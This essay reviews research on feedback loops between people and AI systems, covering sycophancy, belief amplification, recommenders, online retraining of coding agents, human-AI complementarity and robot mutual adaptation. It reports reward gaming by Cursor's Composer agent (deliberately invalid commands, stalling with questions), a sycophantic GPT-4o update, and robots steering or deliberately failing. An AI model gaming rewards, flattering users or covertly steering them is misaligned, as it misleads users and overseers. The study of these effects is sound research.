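The effects in the face experiment were much larger than those in the worked example. The classifier enlarged the bias about fivefold, and people's answers moved on average about 40% of the way towards it. With these values, w(g − 1) is about 1.6, so the bias would grow even if outside evidence removed all of the original bias in each round. This growth could not last long, because a bias in that task cannot exceed 50 points. The factor g would probably also fall as people's answers became more consistent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025)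 simulates another way a loop can level off. An initially unbiased model was repeatedly retrained on outcomes that its own decisions had affected. It became biased, but its error stabilised after about 10,000 steps.

### Why flattery is hard to train away

Sycophancy can create a loop if an AI trained on users' approval becomes more agreeable and then makes users more certain they were right.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people, which seems to be an average of three gaps in percentage points. Their rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39% on ordinary requests for advice. They also endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved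 badly. The human rate there was zero because the researchers had chosen posts that the community judged against the writer. Finally, the models endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what this agreement does to users. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The AI either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship.

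The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where a single flattering reply reduced willingness to repair by 21% to 28%. In their messages to the other person, half of the participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Yet users rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it attracts users and scores well when success is measured by approval. Training can also exaggerate raters' preferences, as the earlier calculation with a 60% majority showed.

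In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company had changed several things at once and says only that user feedback probably contributed to this behaviour.

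### Does sycophancy make people's judgement worse overall?

Critics have questioned the human responses that Cheng and colleagues compared with AI in their experiments. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who argued that online comments and expert answers may not represent everyday conversation, in which people also flatter each other. Meng added that a less sycophantic AI might also seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended judgements by uninvolved people as a fair standard for a system that many users regard as objective, and said that their results held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

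The experiments had no neutral AI, which is a more serious limitation. They compared an AI that took the user's side with one that disapproved, so part of the difference could come from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral AI. One conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make the 1,099 participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. But over three weeks of use, people with the sycophantic AI reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others.

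*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no advice. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Before each decision they said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed it with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they discussed the decision with the AI than when they got no advice. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the AI to move them further apart.

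When the researchers instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, this effect weakened, but people still ended up no further apart than they did without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and keep the useful information. In the simple model, an AI can favour what the user already thinks and still supply enough facts to raise c. The result may not carry over to personal conflicts, because someone choosing an investment has less need to feel innocent than someone who has hurt a friend.

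Findings about what users want seem to conflict, but they fit a preference for some flattery, up to a point. The users studied by Cheng and colleagues preferred the sycophantic AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary version was already about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, and the extra-sycophantic one was far more sycophantic than models on the market. If users do prefer moderate flattery, their approval would push an AI towards a moderate level of sycophancy rather than ever more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no rise in sycophancy in newer models.

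Warning users does not seem to reduce the weight they give to flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an AI that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the AI slightly less and thought it slightly less objective, but the banner did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Asking people whether they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to measure w. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest changing the AI itself, for example so that it asks questions before it validates anyone.

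### Loops within a single conversation

A belief can also grow within one conversation, without any retraining. The user's messages stay in the context, so a suspicious message can prompt a more suspicious reply, which then encourages the user's suspicion. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this bidirectional belief amplification. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

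On their account, the chatbot is sycophantic and tends to adapt to whatever role the conversation suggests. The user contributes confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports existing beliefs. Some people with psychosis also form confident beliefs on little evidence, which would give each reply more weight. Isolation would add to the danger, because it leaves fewer friends or relatives who might question the belief. In the simple model, this means a higher w and a lower c.

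The evidence that this happens to patients is limited to individual cases. Media reports describe delusions, suicides and an attempted homicide in which chatbot use seems to have played a part. Two of the paper's writers have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. Such cases cannot show how often this happens, or whether the illness would have developed without the chatbot.

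Dohnány and colleagues also ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and another played the chatbot. More paranoia in either one led to more paranoia in the other. However, the researchers had told both copies how to behave, and the chatbot's assigned roles ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. The simulation makes the mechanism more plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about how people think.

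A milder version could occur in a coding session. Suppose the developer is convinced that an outside payment service caused a fault in the shop, and the agent looks only for evidence against that service. Every suspicious line it finds stays in its context and makes it more likely to continue the same search. Unlike someone who believes that their colleagues are plotting against them, the developer can usually test the belief by switching the service off. If the fault still occurs, that would end the loop.

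### From one user to a whole population

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, extend the idea to whole societies. They define coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender, a system that suggests videos, products or routes. People's choices become training data, and the trained system makes new suggestions, which affect what people choose next. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders differ from earlier influences such as librarians and television advertisements because they are everywhere, persuade more effectively, record what people do, and can be retrained quickly.

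Effects on a population can differ from effects on each person. A navigation service may send every driver along a sensible route and still cause a traffic jam if too many take it. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which such services could increase travel times once enough drivers used them.

Another simulation shows how a loop can corrupt its own data. A system sent police to the districts where it predicted the most crime. The officers found more crime where they went, and their reports led the system to send even more police there. The resulting picture of crime no longer matched historical records. The researchers corrected this by adjusting for how many officers had been looking, which lowers g in the simple model.

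In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) provide a formal model of how a population might become certain of something false. It has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. The group almost surely fails to reach the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and almost surely reaches it otherwise. With 100 users, the two sides are equal when both weights are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

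The mistake comes from counting the same evidence twice. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent, although it partly repeats what that user and others told it earlier. Unlike the simple model, this one needs no initial bias, because early random errors can be enough. But the result is more likely because the model assumes that users never talk to each other and that the AI has no other source of knowledge. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources work against lock-in, and that the weight given to each person probably falls as a group grows.

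The few experiments on mixed groups suggest that people can also slow such a process. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which AI-only networks lost variety as they revised stories, while networks of people and models balanced creativity and variety better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions in mixed networks end up less polarised.

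### Has anyone observed the full loop in deployed agents?

The clearest example of retraining on users' behaviour comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. One of its models suggests a developer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company trains this model on whether people accept or reject its suggestions.

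*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the result and releases it, sometimes every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

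Composer also learned two unwanted habits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell until engineers monitoring the agent noticed and changed the reward. Both errors came from the reward, not from a bias in users' judgement.

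So people's responses do retrain deployed agents, which then collect new responses. But Cursor does not report whether its users' standards changed. Earlier evidence suggests they could, since developers tend to check less as an agent proves reliable. If a developer stops reading edits closely, a faulty edit is more likely to stay in her code, and the training may count it as a success. The next version would then learn to write changes that get past a less careful reader. No published measurement shows that this has happened at Cursor.

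OpenAI's 2025 update is also evidence for only part of the loop. Users' ratings helped make the model more sycophantic, but the company withdrew it within days, leaving little time for the model to change users and for their changed ratings to train a successor.

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Qiu and colleagues, who analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. Their hypothesis predicts this, but variety also increased in some cases. The drops could have other causes, because a new version can attract different users or encourage different tasks. The data also do not show how much of a new version's training data came from people whom earlier versions had influenced.

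Pedreschi and colleagues say that to trace a full feedback loop, researchers need records of what the system suggested, how people reacted and how the company retrained it, over several rounds. Companies rarely publish any of these. A company like Cursor could test for the loop itself by randomly assigning developers either to an agent that it keeps retraining on their responses or to one that it leaves unchanged. Every few weeks, both groups would judge the same code changes, some with hidden faults, without the agent's help. If the loop amplifies errors, developers with the retrained agent should accept more of the faulty changes than the other group, by a margin that grows over time, and each new version of their agent should produce more faults of the kind they miss.

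## Can people and agents adapt to each other and perform better together?

Two-way influence can also correct errors. If a developer learns which repairs her coding agent tends to get wrong, and the agent's stored notes record what she tends to overlook, the two together may produce better code than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy, and measure it as

complementarity = joint score − the higher of the two scores alone

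Complementarity is a stricter test than augmentation, which requires only that a person do better with AI than without it. Suppose the developer alone repairs 60% of faults correctly, the agent alone 80%, and the two together 75%. The agent has augmented her work by 15 percentage points, but complementarity is −5 points because the pair does worse than the agent alone. A manager who cared only about correct repairs would leave them all to the agent. Augmentation still matters where law, ethics or safety requires a person to take part.

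### How often do people and AI beat the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on AI systems that did not generate text or images. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

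The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments produced both outcomes with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
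| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column is an illustrative calculation of the score a pair would get if it always chose the right answer when either partner had it (for the birds, 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 = 95%). The true maximum is lower if people and the AI find the same cases difficult. The pairs came close to this maximum with the birds. With the reviews, the maximum was well above the AI's score, but the pairs did worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. This matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

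The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and did not differ significantly from zero. Coding with an agent involves both kinds of work, because the developer helps create a change and then decides whether to accept it.

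Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and also found that AI usually helped clinicians without producing full complementarity. In later papers, Moghaddam and Alipour say it was "essentially never reached", while *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* says it was reached less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one assessment followed the other. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing when the assessments were sequential.

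The results in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, seem more positive because most of the studies reported benefits for human-AI teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance. A team can also outperform a clinician alone but do worse than the AI alone.

Studies of generative AI show the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better partner (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The intervals from the two analyses overlap, so this is not good evidence that complementarity has become harder to achieve. Even augmentation is not guaranteed. When teams assessed whether social science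 research could be reproduced, those assisted by AI outperformed AI-led teams but did not outperform human-only teams (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis (about 9%) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done by itself. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably under-represented. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

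Combinations came closer to complementarity, or achieved more of it, when people and AI did different parts of a task (p = 0.031). This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the earlier image-labelling experiment, in which results were best when a classifier passed the images it was unsure about to people. Combining independent judgements can also work. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of several people and several AIs diagnosed written cases most accurately because people and AI make different errors. Neither arrangement requires anyone to adapt, so complementarity alone does not show that a person and an agent have learned to work together.

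### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Most of these experiments tested people who had only just started working with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had answered correctly. Only ten of the 74 papers gave this feedback in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

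Studies with feedback came out better, particularly when the AI also explained its answers. The table shows complementarity in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals:

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check how reliable the AI is. For example, a coding agent may say that a payment failed because of a wrongly formatted date. The explanation sounds equally convincing whether or not it is true. A developer who sees what happens after each repair can learn which of the agent's explanations tend to be right.

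The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and the interval for their estimated effect includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers accounted for each of the other study features in turn.

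Learning may also fail to produce complementarity. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. But following the AI more often can only raise the pair's performance to the AI's level. To outperform the AI, people have to learn which cases it gets wrong. This can be difficult in ordinary work. For example, a fault in an online shop may take weeks to appear and have several possible causes. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

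### How can a robot adapt to someone who is adapting to it?

An agent that adapts to people also has to account for how its own actions change what they do. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a robot arm that people controlled with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. If the person steers towards the left bottle but the robot's program rates the right one as the better choice, the robot can either move towards the right bottle anyway or follow the person to the left one.

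The researchers used a bounded-memory adaptation model to predict how the person would respond. In this model, the person infers the robot's plan from its last k steps. If that plan differs from their own, they switch to it with probability α, which represents their adaptability, and otherwise keep their own. The robot has to estimate α from the person's joystick inputs. The memory limit applies only to the person, so the robot can base its estimate on everything it has observed.

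Suppose that α is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The robot clearly moves towards the right bottle, and the person keeps pushing left. To update its estimate, the robot multiplies each probability by 1 − α, the chance of seeing this response. That gives 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which add up to 1/2. Dividing by 1/2 gives the new probabilities:

| | At first | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
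| α = 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| α = 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| α = 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected chance of switching next time | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/10 |

If the person had switched at the first attempt, the robot would have multiplied by α instead, and its estimate would have risen from 1/2 to 5/6.

The robot must then weigh the chance that the person will switch plans against the penalty for disagreeing. Only the robot's movements affect the bottles, so a robot rewarded only for the result would ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore gave it 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and took away 0.32 points for each step on which it and the person clearly followed different plans. Because a switch would gain one point, a robot that looked only one step ahead would insist if the chance of a switch was more than 0.32. It would insist at first, when the chance was 1/2,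 and yield after one refusal, when the chance was 1/6. The real robot used five possible values of α, was also unsure which bottle the person wanted, and planned further ahead.

In the experiment, 51 people chose which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then designated the other one as better. Each person did the task three times with one of three versions of the robot. For 17 people, the robot always followed their preference, and for 18 it always went to the designated bottle. For the other 16, it estimated how adaptable each person was and then insisted or yielded.

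Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 went along with it at least once, and nine did so on the last attempt. Of the 17 people with the compliant robot, which followed them, 15 kept to their first choice throughout. Teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams with the compliant robot, but significantly lower than teams whose robot ignored the person. People rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored them (p = 0.010). Trust in the adaptive and compliant robots did not differ significantly, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

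However, the performance score measured only how often the robot reached the bottle that the researchers had designated as better, so the robot that ignored people was bound to score highest. The experiment shows that a robot can lead many people to change their plan and still keep fairly high trust, but not that they cleared the table any better. The trust comparison is also flawed, because surprise may explain part of the lower trust among people whose robot ignored them. The researchers report telling the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but mention no such warning for this group.

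*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results from experiments in which people and robots carried a table or moved past each other. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists 69 participants for the table-carrying study. The table won't move if the person and the robot push equally hard in opposite directions, so the robot does not need a separate penalty for disagreement.

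The model treats α as fixed for the whole task. Someone whom a robot has overridden several times may resist more or stop expressing a preference, and a fixed α cannot represent either change. The model is therefore better suited to a few minutes of joint work than to months.

### When is it acceptable for a robot to steer people?

Nikolaidis and colleagues distinguish a robot that assists from one that acts as an equal partner. An assistant tries to satisfy the person's preferences, while an equal partner has its own measure of success and may guide the person towards a way of doing the task that scores better on that measure.

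Steering is easier to justify when it helps people achieve what they already want. Someone who directs the arm towards an unstable grip presumably doesn't want to drop the bottle, so the robot has a good reason to resist. But if they just prefer to clear the left bottle first, the robot would be replacing their goal with its own by resisting. The model treats both cases as choices with a lower reward.

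The robot also needs good reason to think its plan is better. In the experiment, it was right by definition. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of being right, and that switching to the wrong bottle loses a point. A switch then gains only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If there is a 1/2 chance that the person switches, insisting gains 0.1 points and loses 0.32, so the robot should comply from the start.

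People may trust a robot that leads them somewhere they would not have chosen, so high trust does not show that steering is acceptable. A designer could also make the robot more insistent by lowering the penalty for disagreement, and its users might never know. At a minimum, people should know that the robot may steer them, and be able to see where it is heading and refuse easily. A coding agent can meet these conditions by recommending a different software library, giving its reasons, and using the developer's choice if she declines, rather than continuing to put its preferred library into later edits.

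In another model that Nikolaidis and colleagues describe, a robot may fail on purpose to teach a person how the task works. This is harder to defend unless the person has agreed to be taught this way, because they could mistake a deliberate failure for a real one and trust the robot less than they should.

### Can agents learn to work with partners who adapt?

In the bottle experiment, researchers wrote the rule for how people adapt. An agent can instead learn by practising with partners that adapt. One way to do this is to train two agents together, but they may develop habits that work only with each other.

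*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents trained together can fail with unfamiliar partners. The test was a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players have to make one of three salads without talking. Each can add ingredients only from their own side of the kitchen, so they have to settle on the same recipe. The agents succeeded in 100% of games with their training partners but only 18.75% with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar pairs often failed even when both had learned to make the same salad.

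This happens because the two agents learn from each other's behaviour at the same time. For example, one agent might happen to pause beside the plates before making a particular salad. If its partner starts to treat the pause as a signal, both score higher, and training strengthens the habit in both. Biswas and colleagues call such habits signalling conventions. The agents' training doesn't reward them for being understandable to anyone else.

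NestRL avoids this by training agents in stages:

1. The researchers write simple partners by hand, each with a fixed way of playing.
2. They train a second set of agents with these fixed partners. These agents learn to watch what their partner is making and follow.
3. They freeze the second set and train the final agent with it. The final agent learns how its own actions change what a partner does next.

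An agent and its partner never train at the same time, so they cannot invent a private signal together. The frozen partners still adapt during a game, because their fixed rules depend on what the other player has done. Biswas and colleagues prove that this method prevents signalling conventions, provided that the handwritten partners use none and that each new agent learns the best possible response to at least two partners.

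The agents in the second stage learned to wait, choosing a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of games. The final agent learned to lead, choosing first in 79.6% of games, and its partner adopted its recipe in 84% of those. When partners differed in which salads they could make, the final agent often picked up one ingredient and held it to see how the partner reacted. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched recipes 61% of the time. Switching led to success in only 21% of these games, but the agent never succeeded without it.

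The NestRL agent succeeded in 82% of games with new adaptive partners, compared with 63% for the same design without nested training. Nested training also raised the success rates of five other designs, from 35–56% to 68–92%. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the training method than from any particular design. However, the researchers trained the test partners in the same way as the practice partners, so these results do not show how well the agent would work with people.

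The researchers asked 25 people to play two rounds with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, the strongest comparison agent. Each round had five games. Participants delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five games of a round, the delivery rate rose with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, a significant difference (p = 0.008). Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it.

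General practice at the game would have helped with both agents, so it probably does not explain the difference. But the improvement could come from the agent adjusting to each person, from people finding NestRL easier to learn, or from both. Nested training had raised PACE's success rate in simulation from 56% to 83%, but the study with people used PACE without it, so the results do not show how much of NestRL's advantage comes from nested training. The study also cannot test complementarity in the usual sense, because neither player can make a salad alone.

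### Can people adapt without improving the result?

A change in people's behaviour does not always improve the team's performance, as another Overcooked experiment shows. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) analysed 23 people who each played 20 rounds with an agent whose strategy never changed. Over time, people delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves, but the team's total did not change significantly. In a separate study, 18 pairs of people improved steadily.

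McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, so what people learned made little difference to the score. Two people had to develop a joint strategy from scratch, which left them more room to improve. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a round, substantially more than a person and the agent did, so replacing the person with a second copy would have raised the score on this task. The comparison with human pairs is only suggestive, because the researchers recruited for the two studies separately and present the experiments as demonstrations of their software.

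Measuring the total as well as how people divided the work made it possible to detect this adaptation without mistaking it for better teamwork.

### What should an experiment on mutual adaptation measure?

Few studies could detect a lasting improvement from people and agents adapting to each other. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 involved no adaptation by either side. The AI adapted to people in eight, people adapted to the AI in 12, and both adapted in seven. Eleven of the 50 works followed an interaction beyond a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour selected works to cover a wide range of methods, so these counts do not represent the field as a whole.

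Kumar and colleagues searched specifically for research on mutual learning and adaptation and classified about 84% of what they found as two-way. They also found inconsistent use of terms such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation", and several of the experiments they list had ten or fewer participants.

Moghaddam and Alipour recommend testing the same partners repeatedly, comparing each joint result with what the better partner achieves alone, and tracking how people's reliance on the AI changes. For coding, researchers could follow developers for several months, randomly assigning half to an agent that keeps notes on how they work and half to one that starts afresh each time. Within each group, a random half would also get quick feedback on whether the changes they accepted had worked. This would separate the effect of the agent's adaptation from the effect of helping people to learn.

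At regular intervals, the developer and the agent would do comparable tasks separately and together. The researchers should report all three scores, because complementarity can increase while the work gets worse. Suppose the developer first scores 80 alone, the agent 70, and the pair 78, which gives a complementarity of −2. Months later, she has lost some skill and scores 72, the agent still scores 70, and the pair scores 76, so complementarity has risen to 4 even though the joint score has fallen.

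The researchers would also need to record how often the developer accepts faulty changes and rejects sound ones, and how her use of the agent changes. The five-week classroom study showed that the agent rated best after the first session may not be the one rated best at the end. Finally, the researchers could have developers swap agents, along with the notes the agents had built up. If joint scores fell after the swap but the developers' own scores did not, much of the earlier gain would have depended on what each developer and agent had learned about each other.

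## What do people and agents need to know about each other?

A developer who knows that her coding agent often makes mistakes in refund code can write that code herself and leave the agent to repair the rest of the shop. This knowledge is part of her mental model of the agent, which she uses to predict what it will do. The agent also does better work if its context includes what she wants and what she tends to overlook. Neither needs to know everything about the other, and researchers who study human teams have a theory about which knowledge matters.

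### Shared mental models in human teams

In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that expert teams coordinate well because their members have shared mental models, which are compatible pictures of the work and of each other. These let each member predict what the others will need and do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the theory, lists the four models that the 1993 researchers thought each member might hold: the task (what has to happen), the equipment (how the tools work), the team (what each teammate is like) and team interaction (who does what, and who tells whom). Later researchers often reduce these to two, knowledge of the task and of the team.

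In a field study of 71 military combat teams, those whose members had more similar models of the task and of the team performed better. Studies of simulated air combat and business games had similar results. However, much of this evidence is correlational, and success may also give teams more opportunity to form similar models.

The developer's and the agent's models of the task can differ, but their expectations have to be compatible wherever one relies on the other's work. The developer doesn't have to know how the agent searches her files, and the agent doesn't have to know why the firm chose its payment service. But if she assumes that the agent runs all the tests before it submits a change, and the agent's instructions leave the slower tests to her, nobody runs those tests, even though each has a reasonable picture of the task.

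### What changes when one member is a machine?

Two people with different expectations can each adjust, but much of an agent's behaviour is fixed, at least until its maker releases a new version. The 2022 review points out that where behaviour is fixed, there is a correct set of expectations for the person to adopt. Having accurate expectations is then more important than having similar ones. For example, if the program that runs the agent always shortens long sessions, the developer has to learn this, because she can't negotiate it away.

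The term "mental model" can also blur the distinctions Lindley and colleagues draw between the person's mental model, the machine's representations, and the observable fit between their actions. A representation might be a line in the agent's notes or a pattern in its weights, and it may have little effect on what the agent does. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of questions about people's mental states. It was right only about half the time when predicting what those people would do, and 15% of the time when judging their behaviour.

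Newer models also fail to act on what they have recognised. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) examined 1,031 runs in which a model gave in during a conflict with a teammate and so failed its task. In 86% of them, the model had objected at least once. Conversely, a person and an agent can act compatibly without understanding much about each other. If the project's permissions keep the agent out of the billing folder, it can't overwrite her work there, whatever its notes contain about her.

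Yin and colleagues argue that when researchers credit an AI with a "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, they are really observing it predict behaviour. For joint work, whether the agent has a theory of mind matters less than whether its predictions are right and whether it uses them.

### Six models of one job

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, set out who needs a model of what. In their notation, the raised letter or star shows what a model describes: H for the human, R for the AI agent (from "robot") and * for the whole task. The lowered letter shows who holds it, and they drop it when people or agents model themselves. The third column fills in the coding case:

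| Model | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mᴴ | The person's view of her own abilities and aims | She can judge whether a refund is correct, and she wants small changes |
| Mᴿ | The agent's representation of its own abilities and aims | It can edit any file in the shop, and its aim is to make the tests pass |
| M*ₕ | The person's view of the whole job, including what the agent can really do | The agent gets refunds wrong, so she should write that code |
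| M*ᵣ | The agent's representation of the whole job, including what the person can really do | There is a fault to repair, and the developer can catch mistakes in review |
| Mᴿₕ | What the person thinks the agent's representation of itself is | The agent will treat refunds as something it can do |
| Mᴴᵣ | The agent's representation of how the person sees herself | She considers herself responsible for billing |

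There is also a true model of the task, M*, which neither party knows. It would include the refund rules the firm actually applies and what the developer and the agent can actually do.

The difference between M*ₕ and Mᴿₕ matters in practice. A developer who knows only that the agent gets refunds wrong might expect it to stop and ask for help. If she also knows that it will handle refunds like any other job, she will tell it not to process them.

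Zahedi and colleagues use the models to describe two kinds of behaviour. One party can try to change the other's model, as the developer does when she writes an instruction and the agent does when it explains a change. A party can also act on its model of the other, as the developer does when she divides jobs into pieces the agent handles well. Of the 30 works they list in which the AI supplies the information, 21 did not use a model of the person. Researchers who did use one to correct the person's view of a task assumed the model was accurate, but a coding agent's notes about its user may be inaccurate.

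### Why does it matter where an agent's errors fall?

Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 repairs right, and all ten errors fall in a recognisable group of 20 that involve refunds. The developer does those 20 herself, gets 90% of them right, and accepts the agent's other 80 unchecked. Together they get 80 + 18 = 98 repairs right.

An update then lifts the agent to 93, but its seven errors now fall among the 80 repairs that she accepts. She carries on as before, and the team scores 73 + 18 = 91. The table compares this with two other ways of working, assuming that she gets 90% right whichever repairs she does:

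| | Agent does everything | She does 20 chosen at random | She does the 20 refund repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90 | 90 | 98 |
| After the update | 93 | 92.4 on average | 91 |

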